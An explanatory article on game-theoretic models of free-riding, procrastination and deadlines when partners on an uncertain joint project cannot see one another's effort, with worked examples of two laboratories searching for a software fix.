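# Free-riding and procrastination when partners cannot see one another's effort

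## Working on an uncertain project when effort is hidden

When several people or firms work towards a result that will benefit all of them, each has a reason to free-ride, which means doing less because the others' effort will bring it the same benefit. The problem is harder in research, because the partners may not know whether their goal is possible and often cannot observe how hard the others are trying. Since the late 2000s, game theorists have worked out what rational parties do in that position. The economists Alessandro Bonatti and Johannes Hörner wrote two of the central papers in this small branch of the field.

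Two laboratories might each be looking for a fix to a flaw in software that they both use. Whichever finds the fix will publish it, and then both will have it. Neither can see how many people the other has assigned to the search or whether they are working. This is hidden effort, which only the person or firm making it can observe. If six months pass and nobody publishes, the flaw may have no fix, or the other laboratory may have done nothing in the hope of reading about the fix in someone else's paper. The first possibility is a reason for each director to stop paying for the search, while the second is a reason to continue.

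### Shared rewards and shirking

When effort is hidden, partners may work too little even if success is certain. Suppose two partners produce something worth the sum of their efforts, a₁ + a₂, and split it equally, while an effort of a costs the partner who makes it a²/2. Together they do best if each sets a = 1, where a little more effort costs exactly as much as it adds. They then produce 2 at a cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1. Economists call this the planner's solution because it maximises the group's total payoff. But each partner keeps only half of what their effort adds, so each stops at a = ½. Output falls to 1, costs fall to ¼, and the surplus shrinks to ¾. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no party gains by changing only their own.

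Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that dividing the proceeds differently cannot fix this so long as the partners share out everything they produce and can observe only the total. Border (2004) explains why, in terms that fit the example, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes on the proof. If one partner cuts its effort slightly below 1, by an amount d, output falls by d and the shirker saves about d in effort, so its pay must drop by at least d to deter it. Nobody knows who shirked, so the rule has to dock the other partner by d as well. The pay cuts add up to 2d, but output has fallen by only d. With ten partners, the cuts would add up to 10d.

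The solution is to let some of the money leave the team. Suppose each partner receives 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. Full effort costs 0.5, so a partner who expects the other to work will work too. But a partner who expects the other to do nothing will also do nothing, so the scheme makes full effort possible without guaranteeing it. Someone outside the team must keep what the partners do not receive, and Holmstrom thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that shareholders can fill this role without monitoring anyone. Two independent laboratories have no such common owner. And if the problem they are working on may have no solution, a rule that punishes both laboratories for failing to find one could punish them even when they had worked hard.

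### A risky option that teaches something

When a goal may be impossible, effort can bring success, but failure despite effort is evidence that the goal is impossible. The standard model is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player divides time or money between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that may be good or bad, and learns which only by using the risky option. In this literature, experimentation means action that uses resources or carries risk and also reveals whether a project or technology is good.

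*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) illustrates the choice with two examples. In one, health authorities must decide how many patients should get a new drug that is either much better than the established one or little better than a placebo. In the other, a group of oil companies must decide whether to explore an untouched site. In both cases, one party's trial informs everyone, and everyone would rather somebody else ran it.

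In an example using their formulas, the safe option pays 1 a year. A good risky option pays 2 a year on average, in lumps that arrive at random about once a year, and a bad one pays nothing. The players' discount rate equals the rate at which the lumps arrive. A player who cares only about the present will use the risky option if the chance that it is good is at least one half. A lone player who looks ahead will persist until the chance has dropped to one third, because a success would lead to permanently higher payoffs. Two players who want to maximise their joint payoff should persist down to one quarter, because both learn from each trial. But when each considers only their own payoff, in the symmetric equilibrium they give up at one third, as a lone player would. If they start from even odds and have no success, they do about 63 per cent of the work that a planner would have ordered before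 giving up. They also take longer to do it, because both cut back as the chance approaches one third.

The players in this model can take turns experimenting, which spreads the burden more fairly and speeds up learning. Keller and colleagues found that taking turns doesn't change the total amount of experimentation if each player uses only one option at a time and they swap roles a finite number of times. One player must go last, and that player has no reason to experiment more than a lone player would.

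In all of this free-riding, the players see one another's choices and results, so they always agree on the odds. Bolton and Harris (1999) made the same assumption in *Strategic Experimentation*, the paper that started this literature, which models news as a continuous noisy stream. They described information as a public good, which everyone can use no matter who produced it. They also found an encouragement effect that works against free-riding, in which a player may experiment more today so that others will experiment sooner. This effect disappears in the model of Keller and colleagues, because only a success could bring the others back to the risky option, and a player who has had a success has nothing more to learn from them.

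### What silence does to beliefs

How much the two laboratories should read into six quiet months is a matter of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write p for the chance that a fix exists, and q for the chance of hearing nothing if it does. If no fix exists, silence is certain. After a silence the chance that a fix exists is therefore

p × q / (p × q + 1 − p).

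Suppose p, the probability that the fix exists, starts at 50 per cent, and that if the fix exists, a laboratory working full time has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any month. If it exists and both laboratories work full time, the chance that neither finds it in the first month is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a month without success lowers p to just under 45 per cent. Six months without success lower it to 22 per cent. In this good-news model, the only public event is a success, so people grow more pessimistic when none occurs. Economists call the success that ends the project a breakthrough.

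Suppose one laboratory secretly did nothing for those six months. It knows that only one team was searching, so the lack of news is weaker evidence against the project, and it estimates a 35 per cent chance that the project is good. The other laboratory worked throughout and believed its partner was doing the same, so its estimate is 22 per cent. Their estimates differ even though they started from the same odds and saw the same lack of public news. Each estimate is a private belief, meaning a laboratory's own probability that the project is good, which depends on effort the others did not see.

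Silence can also make people more optimistic. This happens in a bad-news model, where the only public events are breakdowns, meaning accidents that prove a risky technology bad. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of lithium-ion batteries, which aircraft makers adopted because they weigh less than the older nickel-cadmium kind. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350 after a series of incidents in which people suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

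The same arithmetic applies with good and bad swapped. Suppose a new battery design is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad design gives each firm using it a 10 per cent chance of a public fire every month, and a good design never catches fire. If two firms use the battery for six months without a fire, the chance that the design is good rises from 50 to 78 per cent. But if one of the firms has secretly kept its old batteries, it knows that only the other firm was testing the new design, and it puts the chance at 65 per cent.

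So the two kinds of news have opposite effects on a partner that secretly idles. The idle laboratory is more hopeful than its partner, while the firm that held back is more worried. In their survey of the field, *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out that hope draws the laboratory back to work, while worry gives the firm a further reason to wait.

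### Who sees what

Whether such gaps in belief can open depends on whether the parties can observe one another's effort and, separately, whether they can observe the results. Hörner and Skrzypacz give everyday examples in which only one is visible. Co-authors see one another's output but not the hours behind it, while consumers see what their neighbours buy but have to guess whether they like it.

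Both of the papers by Bonatti and Hörner combine hidden effort with public results. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner 2011) is a good-news model. Hörner and Skrzypacz suggest picturing collaborators in different places who share a Dropbox folder. If anyone solves the problem, the solution immediately appears there for everyone to see, but the folder doesn't record who has been trying. Each collaborator bears the burden of its own effort, but one success gives everyone the same reward. The payoff spillover, which is the part of the benefit from one party's success that goes to the others, is therefore as large as it can be. The collaborators put in less effort than the group would want, and they procrastinate. Procrastination here is a rational choice to put off effort in the hope that someone else succeeds first, rather than weakness of will.

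*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016; journal version 2017) is the bad-news counterpart. One of its examples is tax evasion by people who do not know how good the authorities are at detecting it. The decision to evade is private, but getting caught is usually public. A breakdown costs only the party that suffers it and gives the others only information, so there is no payoff spillover. In equilibrium, each party chooses at random when to start using the risky technology, so their beliefs diverge.

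Results can be private too. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) models two players who see each other's choices but not the results, so when one keeps going, the other can't tell whether that player has already succeeded or is merely persistent. Hörner and Skrzypacz had described this arrangement ten years earlier as largely unsolved. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) hides both effort and results, and lets a partner who has succeeded keep quiet about it so that the other goes on working. Unlike the other models here, it assumes that the project is feasible.

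| | Everyone sees the results | Each party sees only its own results |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone sees the effort** | Bolton and Harris; Keller and colleagues; Keller and Rady | Renault and colleagues |
| **Effort is hidden** | Bonatti and Hörner, *Collaborating* (breakthroughs); Bonatti and Hörner, *Learning to Disagree* (breakdowns) | Campbell and colleagues |

The two laboratories belong in the lower left cell as long as whichever one finds the fix publishes it. If a laboratory might withhold its discovery, they belong in the cell to the right.

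### The kinds of evidence

Most of what economists know about these situations comes from theory. The theorems are exact, but they assume that the parties apply Bayes' rule without error and know the odds of success, the costs and the rewards. There have been few laboratory experiments in which volunteers play such games for money. Industry records are more plentiful but harder to interpret. Bonatti and Hörner point, for example, to the uneven pace at which American states took up hybrid corn, tractors, computers and the heart drugs called beta-blockers. They describe such records as broadly consistent with their model. A stronger claim would probably not be justified, since states differ in many ways besides what they can see of one another.

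There is very little direct evidence on the safety effort of artificial intelligence developers, meaning the staff, computing power and time they spend on making their systems safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research has high upfront costs and large benefits for firms that did not pay for it, so we should strongly suspect that the industry does too little exploratory work. The paper infers this from the nature of the research, without measuring what any firm spends. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to modelling the industry itself. In its model, two firms choose at each moment how fast to advance, and danger grows as the leader moves further past a safety threshold. But the threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so neither can free-ride on the other's safety effort.

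## Theory: why hidden effort on a shared project is low and late

The two laboratories looking for the same software fix are in the position that Bonatti and Hörner modelled in *Collaborating*. With a few numbers added, we can calculate how hard each laboratory will search and how much they together lose compared with the planner's solution.

### The model

A group of n partners works on a project. With probability p₀ the project is good, meaning that a fix exists. Otherwise it is bad, and no amount of work will succeed. At every moment each partner chooses a hidden effort between 0 and 1, where 1 is full capacity. If the project is good, success arrives at a rate equal to the partners' total effort, so one partner at full capacity would need a year on average, and two would need six months. The first success ends the project and gives every partner a prize worth 1. A year's work at full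 capacity costs a partner c. Partners discount the future at rate r per year.

In the example that follows, the laboratories initially believe there is an even chance that a fix exists (p₀ = 0.5). A year of full-capacity searching costs each laboratory a quarter of what the fix is worth to it (c = 0.25). Each laboratory values a benefit a year away about 10 per cent less than the same benefit today (r = 0.1).

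As long as nobody succeeds, the belief p that the project is good falls with the total work done. If the partners have together put in X years of full-capacity work, a good project would still be unsolved with probability e^(−X). By Bayes' rule, then,

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(−X).

One year of fruitless work takes the belief from 50 per cent down to 27 per cent, whoever did the work.

For a laboratory with no partner, a little more effort costs c per unit and wins the prize with probability p per unit, so it is worthwhile as long as p is greater than c. Because waiting would only postpone the prize, the laboratory works at full capacity until its belief that a fix exists has fallen to 25 per cent, which takes 1.1 years, and then gives up. If a fix exists, the laboratory has a two-thirds chance of finding it in that time. Unlike the lone player of Keller and colleagues, it has no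 reason to continue once more work is no longer worth its immediate cost, because the first success ends the project.

### Work now or a moment later

A laboratory with a partner also finds the work worth doing at any belief above 25 per cent, but it may do better to delay it. For example, it could do a small piece of work today or after a short wait.

Waiting has a price. The work has a net value of p − c per unit, and delaying that value costs r(p − c) per unit of time. But during the wait one of the other partners may succeed, which happens at a rate of p times their total effort. The laboratory then collects the prize without having done the work, and saves c. It doesn't put the prize at risk by waiting for someone else, because it gets the same prize whoever succeeds. So waiting is better whenever

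c × p × (others' total effort) > r(p − c).

At the start of the example, waiting costs 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the other laboratory is working at full capacity, waiting brings a gain of 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, five times as much. It would be foolish to work. But the other laboratory can make the same calculation, and if neither works, each pays the price of waiting and gets nothing for it. When the partners all follow the same plan, the only equilibrium lies in between, with each of them working just enough to leave the others indifferent between now and later. Setting the two sides equal gives

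others' total effort = r(1/c − 1/p),

and each partner's effort is that amount divided by n − 1.

At even odds the formula gives 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. With two laboratories, each one's only partner must supply the whole 0.2, so each works at 0.2 of its capacity. With five, each one's four partners supply the 0.2 between them, so each works at 0.05 of its capacity. Hörner and Skrzypacz confirm that this kind of part-time effort is the model's only symmetric equilibrium.

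The formula sometimes gives more effort than a partner can supply. Suppose the search were slower, so that one laboratory at full capacity would need ten years on average to find an existing fix, and that ten years of work cost the same quarter of the prize. Counted in ten-year units, the discount rate is now 1, and the formula gives 2, but the other laboratory can supply at most 1. Both laboratories then work at full capacity until their belief that a fix exists has fallen to one third, after which they start to reduce their effort. Waiting for a partner who is unlikely to succeed soon has little benefit, so procrastination is worst on projects that somebody could finish quickly.

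### Why the work dwindles but never stops

As time passes without a success, p falls, and so does the effort given by the formula. In the example with two laboratories, each starts at 0.2 of capacity. After a year each is down to 0.16 and puts the chance that a fix exists at 41 per cent. After five years the effort is 0.03 and the belief is 27 per cent. After ten years each laboratory does the equivalent of about half a day's full-capacity work a year. Bonatti and Hörner found that, in general, collaboration dwindles but doesn't stop until the project succeeds.

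The laboratories can't stop early. If both planned to quit for good when the belief reached 30 per cent, each would want to go back to work at that point, because more work would still be worth more than it cost and neither could expect the other to do it.

The two laboratories also cannot finish the job by a set date. If both worked steadily until the belief fell to 25 per cent, then near the end the work would be worth hardly more than its cost, and a short wait would lose almost nothing. A partner's success during that wait would still save the full cost of the work, so both laboratories would rather wait. To keep them from preferring to wait, effort has to shrink along with the value of the remaining work. As effort shrinks, the belief falls more slowly, so it approaches 25 per cent but never reaches it.

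The long delay comes from free-riding, which would occur even if the laboratories had no doubt that a fix existed. Doubt makes their effort decline over time. If both laboratories knew there was a fix, p would stay at 1 and each would work at a constant 0.3 of capacity. They would take 1.7 years on average to find it, although two laboratories at full capacity would need only six months. When they are unsure whether a fix exists but do find one, they also take 1.7 years on average.

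Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, describes the decline differently. A project needs an unknown amount of work, which in the 2011 model may be infinite. The more work the partners have done without success, the more likely it is that the task is endless, and the less they can expect from another hour of work. Külpmann's own model covers many patterns of uncertainty and assumes that extra effort becomes more burdensome the harder a partner is already working. He finds that effort can decline over time only if past failure makes further work less promising and the partners also discount the future.

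### Why a larger group is slower

Adding partners reduces the effort of the whole group as well as the effort of each member. The reason is that the amount of work by others that leaves a partner indifferent is the same in a group of any size. At even odds in the example it is always 0.2. In a pair, each laboratory supplies 0.2 for the other's benefit, and together they do 0.4. In a group of five, each needs to see 0.2 coming from the other four, which takes only 0.05 apiece, so the total is 0.25. The general expression for the group's total effort is

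n/(n − 1) × r(1/c − 1/p).

The fraction in front equals 2 for a pair and falls towards 1 as the group grows. In a very large group, total effort at even odds would be barely above 0.2, about a fifth of what a single laboratory would do alone. This happens even though every member gets the full prize, which makes a success worth more to a larger group.

| | One laboratory alone | Two laboratories | Five laboratories |
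|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each at the start | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Total effort at the start | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Years until half of the eventual work is done | 0.55 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance of finding an existing fix within a year | 63% | 30% | 21% |
| Chance of finding it within five years | 67% | 63% | 56% |
| Chance of ever finding it | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Chance of ever finding it under a planner | 67% | 86% | 95% |

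The third row agrees with Bonatti and Hörner's general result that success, if it comes at all, takes longer when there are more partners.

The result depends on the assumption that a single lucky breakthrough can finish the project at any moment. In *Projects and Team Dynamics*, Georgiadis (2014) instead studied projects that advance gradually and whose progress the team can see, and found that members of a larger team work harder than members of a smaller one when the project is far enough from completion.

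### Too little and too late

The first of the group's two separate problems is that the laboratories do too little work in total, because each stops finding it worthwhile when p falls to c. At that point a unit of effort has a 25 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1 to the laboratory making the effort, but success would also bring 1 to its partner. A planner would count both prizes and continue until the belief reached c/n, or 12.5 per cent for a pair. If a fix exists, the planner would find it with probability 6/7, compared with 2/3 for the two laboratories left to themselves. With five laboratories, the planner would continue until the belief reached 5 per cent and would find an existing fix with probability 18/19.

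The work the laboratories do also comes too late. Their total effort equals 1.1 years of one laboratory working at full capacity. Two laboratories could finish that in less than seven months, but they spread it over unlimited time.

Each laboratory's expected payoff is the discounted prize minus the discounted cost of the work. With two laboratories, it is 0.194 each in equilibrium. If they did the same total amount of work at full capacity from the start, it would be 0.218. If they then kept working until the belief reached 12.5 per cent, as a planner would, it would be 0.247. Delay and early stopping therefore lower the payoff by about the same amount in this example. In a group of five, both losses are larger, at about 0.06 per laboratory from delay and 0.08 from stopping early.

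A laboratory still does better with partners, even though the group wastes part of the gain from working together. Each member of the group of five can expect a payoff of 0.230, compared with 0.109 for a laboratory on its own, because the others bear most of the cost of the search.

More patient partners do no better, because effort in equilibrium is proportional to the discount rate. If r is 0.05 instead of 0.1, each laboratory works half as hard at every belief and everything takes twice as long. The lower rate also halves the loss from a year's delay, so the two changes cancel exactly and each laboratory's expected payoff is still 0.194.

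*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) calculates a two-round version of the model as a benchmark for a laboratory experiment, and hidden effort is again low and late. Two partners start with even odds that their project is good, and a breakthrough pays each of them €13. On a good project, the chance of a breakthrough in a round is the average of their two efforts, and an effort of e costs the partner who makes it 2e². The efficient plan is for both to give 100 per cent in the first round. A good project is then certain to succeed, so a failure proves that the project is bad and neither partner needs to do anything in the second round. In equilibrium with hidden effort, each partner gives 34 per cent in the first round and 65 per cent in the second, and a good project succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. Effort rises here, rather than dwindling as before,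 because the second round is the last and the partners can't put the work off any further.

### A partner that secretly idles

In this equilibrium, each laboratory does what the other expects, so they always agree on the odds. Their beliefs would differ only if one of them departed from the plan.

Suppose one of the two laboratories secretly does nothing for the first 1.7 years while its partner follows the plan. The partner assumes that both have followed it, so it now puts the chance that a fix exists at 37 per cent. The idle laboratory knows that only half of the planned work was done, so it puts the chance at 43 per cent.

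The laboratory that followed the plan can still expect to gain exactly as much from a short wait as it would lose, about 0.012. The idle laboratory is more hopeful, so it values the work more. It would lose 0.018 by waiting and gain only 0.014, because its partner has by now slowed to 0.13 of capacity. It does best to search at full capacity for nearly four months, until it has done all the work it skipped. Its belief then matches its partner's again, and it returns to the original plan. It has gained nothing from the secret break. It was slightly more hopeful than its partner from the first day of idling, and would have done slightly better to start work at once.

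Hörner and Skrzypacz describe such a departure as self-correcting. A laboratory that secretly works harder than planned also corrects itself, because it becomes more pessimistic than its partner and then eases off. Bonatti and Hörner, looking back on the model in *Learning to Disagree*, call this behaviour mean-reverting. This is why the partners can settle on a steady part-time effort without choosing their plans at random.

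The self-correction makes cheating less of a concern, but it doesn't help the group, because it only returns an idle laboratory to the equilibrium plan, in which effort is already too low and too late.

### When one partner does all the work

All of these results assume that the partners behave alike, but Bonatti and Hörner note that the model has other equilibria. In one, a single laboratory searches at full capacity until the belief reaches 25 per cent, as it would if it were alone, while the other does nothing. The idle laboratory does better by waiting because its partner is working so hard, and the working laboratory keeps searching because nobody will do the work for it.

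This arrangement is unfair but faster, ending the search in 1.1 years. The working laboratory can expect 0.109 and the idle one 0.319, a total of 0.428, against 0.388 when they share the work equally. It removes most of the loss from delay but not the loss from stopping too early, because whoever does the work still stops at 25 per cent. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, prove a similar result for two players who take turns to move and can see each other's choices and results. The players give up after the same number of failed trials in every equilibrium, and only the timing differs.

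Külpmann's related model also has many uneven equilibria. He sets them aside because the partners are identical and because costs in his model rise so steeply that the group does best by sharing the work equally. Two laboratories that have not spoken to each other would probably struggle to reach an uneven outcome anyway. Each would prefer to be the idle one, and if both are idle, nothing gets done. An uneven outcome is more plausible if they can talk, or if everyone already regards one of them as responsible for the software, and it would also be better for them as a group.

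### Paying the one who succeeds

The model gives every partner the same reward for a success, which causes much of the trouble. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) examines giving a larger reward to the partner that makes the breakthrough, starting with the case where partners can see one another's effort. If the other partners gain too much from the breakthrough, everyone free-rides and the group gives up too soon. If they lose by it, everyone continues a failing project for too long, for fear that someone else will succeed first. One division of the rewards leads partners acting in their own interest to do what a planner would order. It leaves those who did not make the breakthrough exactly as well off as if they had carried on with their ordinary business.

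In the example with two laboratories, this means the laboratory that did not find the fix gives its whole gain of 1 to the finder, which ends up with 2. A laboratory then gains nothing from its partner's success and has no reason to wait for it, so both work at full capacity from the beginning. Because a success is now worth 2 to whichever laboratory achieves it, they continue until the belief has fallen to 12.5 per cent, as the planner would.

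Wu shows that the same contract works when effort is hidden, as long as the partners can tell who made the breakthrough. They usually can, so the money can stay within the team. In Holmstrom's problem, some of it had to leave the team because nobody could tell who had shirked.

The two laboratories would know who had published the fix, but they would still have to arrange the payment. A fix makes a laboratory's own systems safer, and the laboratory cannot transfer that benefit, so it would have to promise in advance to pay the finder in money. The remedy also requires partners whose effort is equally productive. Wu finds that if one partner is more productive, as when one laboratory is better at finding fixes, a bonus for the finder can be set correctly for that partner but will not make the other behave efficiently.

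## Theory: what a deadline does

The two laboratories search slowly because each can put off work until next month, by which time the other may have found the fix. A deadline, here a date after which success brings no prize, limits how long they can put work off. Examples are the date a grant runs out or a competition stops taking entries. Bonatti and Hörner concluded that deadlines help a team whose members can't see one another's effort. A deadline would help the two laboratories slightly, but they would struggle to keep to it.

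### Why waiting stops paying

On the last day before the deadline, a laboratory cannot make up work it puts off. Each unit of effort it skips saves it c but loses it a chance p of winning the prize, so it works at full capacity as long as p is greater than c. Without a deadline, it could do the work slightly later and lose only a little interest on the same net gain.

This reasoning extends back from the last day, but only so far. Suppose all n partners plan to work at full capacity until the deadline, T years away, and one of them considers doing slightly less at the start. It can't catch up later, because it will already be working as hard as it can. A unit of work now costs c and wins the prize with probability p₀. But a success now also ends the project, so the partner forgoes whatever the remaining time would have brought it. Write W for the value of that remaining time if a fix exists.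 Working now is worthwhile if

p₀ × (1 − W) ≥ c, which is the same as W ≤ 1 − c/p₀.

If a fix exists, n partners at full capacity find it at a rate of n per year. Each partner therefore gains at a rate of n − c for as long as the search lasts. Later moments count for less, partly because of discounting and partly because somebody may already have succeeded, and together these reduce their weight at a rate of r + n. Adding up the T years gives

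W = ((n − c)/(r + n)) × (1 − e^(−(r + n)T)).

A longer deadline raises W, since it gives the others more time to do the job. The longest deadline that produces full effort from start to finish is the one at which W exactly equals 1 − c/p₀:

((n − c)/(r + n)) × (1 − e^(−(r + n)T)) = 1 − c/p₀.

For the two laboratories, the first fraction is 1.75/2.1, or 0.833, and the right-hand side is 0.5. The last bracket must therefore be 0.6, which makes T about 0.44 years, or just over five months. Five laboratories would need a deadline of about eight weeks, because each has four others to wait for.

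A laboratory that is willing to start at full capacity is also willing to continue. It grows more pessimistic as the weeks pass without a fix, but in the example the value of the remaining time falls faster.

If the deadline is further away than this, the laboratories free-ride until it gets close. With a year to go, each works at just under a fifth of its capacity for nearly eight months, following the same rule as when there is no deadline, and then at full capacity for the last four months.

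### What the two laboratories gain

| Deadline | How each laboratory works | Chance of finding an existing fix | Belief at the end if nobody has succeeded | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Full capacity throughout | 39% | 37.8% | 0.139 |
| Just over five months | Full capacity throughout | 58% | 29.5% | 0.197 |
| One year | Slowly, then at full capacity | 61% | 28.1% | 0.195 |
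| None | At a fifth of capacity, then less and less | 67% | approaches 25% | 0.194 |
| None, with a planner in charge | Full capacity for almost a year | 86% | 12.5% | 0.247 |

The five-month deadline is the best one for this pair, and it speeds up the search. If a fix exists, they have a 58 per cent chance of finding it by the deadline. Without a deadline, they would have a 15 per cent chance in the same five months and would need almost three and a half years to reach 58 per cent. Yet each laboratory's payoff rises only from 0.194 to 0.197, about a twentieth of the way to the planner's 0.247. With five laboratories the gain is smaller, from 0.230 to 0.231.

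The gain is so small because the five-month deadline was set so that each laboratory is only just willing to work at the start, which requires W to equal 1 − c/p₀, or 0.5 here. W is also 0.5 when there is no deadline and each laboratory is indifferent between working now and waiting. If a fix exists, the laboratories are therefore no better off with the deadline. They get the fix sooner, but they also do more of the work sooner and may run out of time.

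The deadline's whole benefit comes from the case where there is no fix. In that case, each laboratory spends a discounted 0.107 on the search with the deadline and 0.112 without it. Campbell and colleagues similarly explain that a deadline helps in this model because partners who free-ride learn too slowly whether the project is feasible, and a deadline makes them learn faster.

A deadline therefore doesn't help if everyone already knows that a fix exists. Each laboratory's payoff is then 0.75 both with no deadline and with the longest deadline that produces full effort, which in this case is about 13 months. Any shorter deadline would lower the payoff. Campbell and colleagues prove the same result for a version of their own model in which successes are public and the project is certain to be feasible.

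### Stopping while the work still pays

If nobody has found a fix when the five months end, both laboratories put the chance that one exists at 29.5 per cent. Working is worthwhile for a laboratory whenever that chance is above 25 per cent. If they carried on without a new deadline, each could expect to gain another 0.028. So both would want an extension, and each would know that the other wanted it.

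But the deadline has no effect if both laboratories expect to carry on after the fifth month. The remaining time is then worth 0.56 to a laboratory if a fix exists, instead of 0.5, so full effort on the first day is no longer worthwhile. The laboratories wait for each other, as they would with no deadline. For the deadline to work, both must be sure on the first day that they will refuse an extension, even though both will want one five months later.

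A promise to each other to stop is unlikely to be enough, because neither laboratory can see whether the other has stopped, and if one did stop, the other would have even more reason to continue. Giving the decision to someone who cares about the result would not help much either. A funder who wanted the fix for the benefit of both laboratories would, like the planner, want the search to continue until the belief reached 12.5 per cent, and so would be tempted to extend the grant.

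The most credible deadlines are those that nobody involved can move, such as the closing date of somebody else's competition, but such a date would fall at the right moment only by luck. The prize must also disappear when the deadline passes. A fix for shared software is as useful in the sixth month as in the fifth, so the laboratories would have to remove the benefit of finding it late, perhaps by agreeing to a large fine. A laboratory that found the fix in the sixth month would then have a good reason to keep quiet about it.

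### When partners can hide a success

Concealment can also occur before a deadline, which changes the deadline's effect. In the model of Campbell and colleagues, two partners work on a project that is certain to be feasible. Either can launch it at any time, and each year of delay leaves both worse off. A first success adds a lot to the project's value, and a second adds less. A partner can prove its success to the other but doesn't have to.

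In one of their examples, two founders are looking for investors. Suppose a founder who searches full time finds an investor once a year on average, at a personal cost of €100,000 a year. The first investor is worth €250,000 to each founder, and a second is worth another €50,000 to each. A year's delay costs each of them €10,000. A founder who has found an investor will stop looking, because a second isn't worth the cost of the search. That founder then only has to decide whether to tell the other founder.

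Campbell and colleagues show that whether a founder announces a success depends on the time left. When the deadline is far away, each founder searches at a tenth of capacity, which is the ratio of the cost of delay to the cost of effort. A partner who works so little probably won't bring in a second investor soon, so whoever finds the first one announces it and they launch. Closer to the deadline, a founder who has found an investor keeps quiet. The other founder, believing that the company may still have no investor, searches hard and may bring in a second one, worth another €50,000 to each of them. For the founder who is waiting, the chance of that gain outweighs the €10,000 a year that the delay costs. In this example, the silence begins three years and nine months before the deadline.

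The partners waste time by shirking when the deadline is far off and by concealing success when it is near. The best deadline is the longest one that prevents shirking altogether. Here that is about 17 months, and a founder who hasn't yet succeeded works at full capacity until the end.

| Deadline | Payoff to each founder |
|---|---|
| Six months | €121,000 |
| About 17 months | €174,000 |
| Three years and nine months, or longer | €150,000 |
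| Best possible outcome: both work flat out and launch at the first success | €195,000 |

The deadline recovers about half of what the founders lose by acting separately, far more than it did for the two laboratories, because a founder can conceal success. A founder who finds an investor can rest while the other keeps working, and this private advantage makes success worth pursuing. If every success were public, no deadline could bring the founders more than €150,000 each.

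Concealment also has a drawback, because both founders may find investors, stop working and wait for each other. There is a 56 per cent chance that this happens by the 17-month deadline. Any deadline between 17 months and three years and nine months makes this worse, because the founders do the same total amount of work but spread it over a longer time and launch on the last day. Campbell and colleagues compare this to Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available.

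They suggest two ways to reduce the waste. One is to lower the reward gradually instead of cutting it off on a fixed date. In the example, a reward that falls by €90,000 a year would lead both founders to work at full capacity and announce a success at once, but somebody outside the partnership would have to receive the deducted money. The other is to appoint a moderator, who hears each founder's report of a success in confidence and launches the company only when both have reported. The founders could then work at full capacity without a deadline. A deadline might even do harm, because it would give them another way to end the wait. The moderator should be self-interested, because in this example one who cared about the founders' costs would launch after the first report, and neither founder would report if they knew this.

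Commitment is less of a problem for the founders than for the two laboratories. Campbell and colleagues found other equilibria in which both founders launch at a set time, whether or not they have succeeded, because each expects the other to do so. That time works like a deadline, although nobody outside imposed it. The laboratories cannot create such a deadline, because neither can end the other's search.

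### When rushing is expensive

In both of these models, a month of full effort costs the same as ten months at a tenth of capacity, so a team incurs no extra cost by cramming its work into a short period. This is often unrealistic. Külpmann instead assumes that cost rises with the square of effort, so working twice as hard for half as long costs twice as much.

He proves that effort always rises in the period just before the deadline, which he calls a last-minute rush. In an example with two partners and a feasible project, success arrives at a rate equal to their total effort, the prize is 1, and an effort of a reduces a partner's payoff by a² a year. At the same discount rate as before, each works at a steady 0.15 if there is no deadline. With a distant deadline, each starts near 0.15 and climbs to 0.5 on the final day. The partners hold back early on because success today would end their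 chance to succeed later with less effort of their own. That chance shrinks as the deadline approaches and is gone on the final day.

A planner's effort would also rise, reaching 1 on the final day in this example. A late surge is consistent with both free-riding and the best possible plan, so Külpmann advises managers not to punish a team simply because it works hardest at the end.

Külpmann adds that the 2011 model of Bonatti and Hörner has no last-minute rush, because rising costs drive the effect. That is correct for their model without a deadline, where effort only dwindles, and for their planner, who works at full capacity from the start. But their partners do rush once they face a deadline. With a year to go, the two laboratories in the example jump from 17 per cent of capacity to 100 per cent for the last four months. This doesn't strictly meet Külpmann's definition, which requires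 effort to keep rising until the end, because their effort stays flat once it reaches the maximum. Rising costs turn the jump into a gradual climb and make the planner's effort climb as well, but the partners would rush even without them.

Külpmann also separates the effect of a deadline from the effect of work already done. The effect of past work depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the next unit of work will finish the project given that all the previous work has not. If a team is checking ten servers for a single fault, the hazard rate rises with every server it rules out, from one in ten at the first to one in five at the sixth, so past effort encourages everyone to work harder. On a project that may be impossible, the hazard rate falls with every failure, so past effort discourages them. He therefore recommends small teams for doubtful projects and larger ones for projects where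 each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Whether secret idling corrects itself, as it does for the two laboratories, also depends on the hazard rate. In *Procrastination and Projects*, an earlier version of the paper, Külpmann (2015) points out that idling does not correct itself when the hazard rate is rising. The idle partner knows that the team has ruled out less than the others think, so it is less hopeful than they are and works less in future as well. If the hazard rate rises steeply enough, the gap between their beliefs keeps growing.

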